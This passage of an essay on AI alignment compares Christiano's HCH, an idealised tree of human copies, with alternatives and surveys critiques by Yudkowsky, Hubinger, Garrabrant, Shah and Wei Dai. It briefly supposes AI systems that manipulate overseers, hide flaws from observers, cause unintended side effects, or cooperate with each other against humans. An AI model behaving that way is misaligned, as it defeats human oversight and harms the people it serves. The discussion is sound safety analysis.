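Whether HCH would do better than the alternatives depends on what the alternatives are, and writers on both sides often change which ones they compare it with without saying so.

Christiano often compares AI with a single trustworthy person. To decide whether a problem falls within his research, he asks whether it would also arise with a secure human in the AI's place. This is a sensible way to divide up the work, but a poor test of whether a tree is safe. A careful person's thinking does little harm, partly because one person can do only a limited amount of it. If Hugh has a bad theory of social good, he may waste $100,000. If a tree spends 3 million years of thought applying the same theory, and governments act on the results, the harm could be enormous.

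An ordinary institution is a closer match in size. A commenter called Eli observed that companies achieve things no individual could and misbehave only moderately. Eli attributed the moderation to executives having a fairly good picture of the whole, and to small teams not having enough power to do anything really terrible. The Hugh at the top also has a picture of the whole, but it consists of ten messages. He has no courts, customers or journalists to tell him when that picture is wrong, but he does have a staff who all share his aims, which executives don't.

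Yudkowsky distrusts long chains of delegation. He imagines voters who elect representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who elect others slightly smarter again, and so on up to the government. He doubts that this would get rid of exploitative politicians. HCH is less vulnerable because each Hugh delegates to his equal rather than to someone who might outwit him, although the tree as a whole could still outwit all of them.

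But anyone who could build ideal HCH could also build a much stronger rival, an institution of exact copies. One critic wrote that copying people could change everything, but that HCH seems a terrible way to organise the copies. Another suggested that a trusted team of people running on computers at high speed could prevent dangerous AI and work out what to do next. Such a team could hold meetings, train specialists and remember its earlier work. Yudkowsky thinks that a civilization of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do good things, though it could also go wrong in its own ways.

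According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's copies lived for only a day because nobody could collect enough training examples if each took a month. This reason doesn't apply to ideal copies, which need no training examples. A short limit still protects Hugh from fatigue and changing values, but the limit that suits training seems unlikely to be the best one for this purpose. People who study HCH as an ideal may therefore be studying a design that was compromised to make training practical.

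HCH can also be compared with civilization as it is, which contains people who disagree with each other and runs experiments, but is slow and already has plenty of ways to destroy itself. Hubinger points out that doing nothing carries no risk of *directly* causing a catastrophe, but doesn't reduce existing risks. Someone who rejects HCH may also end up with another kind of AI. One proposal Hubinger reviews would train agents together in a simulated world that rewards cooperation, but it is hard to know how such agents would turn out. They might cooperate with each other but not with us. A tree of people looks reassuring by comparison. Christiano similarly argued to Yudkowsky that the hard problems facing his own approach also face the other approaches.

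A safer AI can make the world more dangerous if people are more likely to use it. One commenter on Christiano's plans worried that an AI that looked safe but wasn't would tempt people who would never use an obviously dangerous one. Suppose an ordinary powerful AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if used, but people are so afraid of it that there is only a 20% chance anyone will use it. The overall risk is 6%. If an AI modelled on HCH has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, but an 80% chance of being used, the overall risk is 8%. These figures are invented. The commenter accepted that much of this applies to all safety research. It would matter less if people were going to use the more dangerous system anyway.

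### Aiming at a person

An ideal can be safe even when it is dangerous to aim at. Yudkowsky praises Christiano's idea because an exact copy of a person has only the properties that the person already has. By contrast, most training rewards a result without controlling what else comes with it. Someone who rewards a program for solving a Rubik's Cube may get one that also uses the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals.

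Yudkowsky thinks a perfect imitation of Hugh would be hard to build, because imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games a scholar can't tell from the player's. An AI that could imitate Hugh perfectly would therefore have to be extremely powerful, and someone would already have had to make it safe. A slightly worse imitation may be fine or useless, depending on what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with an AI that behaved exactly like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points. But if an AI merely seemed human to human observers, that wouldn't rule out flaws they can't detect.

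Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hopes that a smarter overseer can recognise harmful side effects, and that better techniques can find the situations in which an AI would behave badly. He wants imperfect imitations to be clumsy without being malicious. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. So even a proof that ideal HCH is safe wouldn't show that a system that only approximates it is safe.

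Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspects that aiming at human judgment may itself be a mistake. In a conversation recorded in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), he argues that an AI that models people to help them looks very much like one that models them to manipulate them, and that overseers may never learn to tell the two apart. They might have a better chance of checking that an AI is modeling physics and not people at all.

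Shah replied that what an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task, so Christiano's training method could produce an AI that was excellent at physics but knew little about humans. Garrabrant answered that the method also has people judge *how* the AI reasons, and that their judgments reveal a lot about them. Shah found this plausible. He still thought that nobody was likely to succeed with very little modelling of humans, and he wanted more work on oversight.

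If an AI is aiming at HCH itself, Garrabrant's worry is hard to avoid. When Hugh asks about rockets, the correct output is whatever his copies would say, including their hesitations and mistakes. An AI that ignored Hugh and simply gave good answers about rockets would no longer be aiming at HCH.

In November 2025, Wei Dai still listed iterated amplification, Christiano's broader plan for training AI with the help of earlier versions of itself, among ideas with problems. Wei Dai wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work". This is one long-standing critic's opinion of the whole plan, including the training, so it is weak evidence about the ideal tree or about what other researchers now think. Wei Dai would prefer to pause or stop AI development and return to the problem of philosophical competence when people are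 smarter and understand philosophy better.
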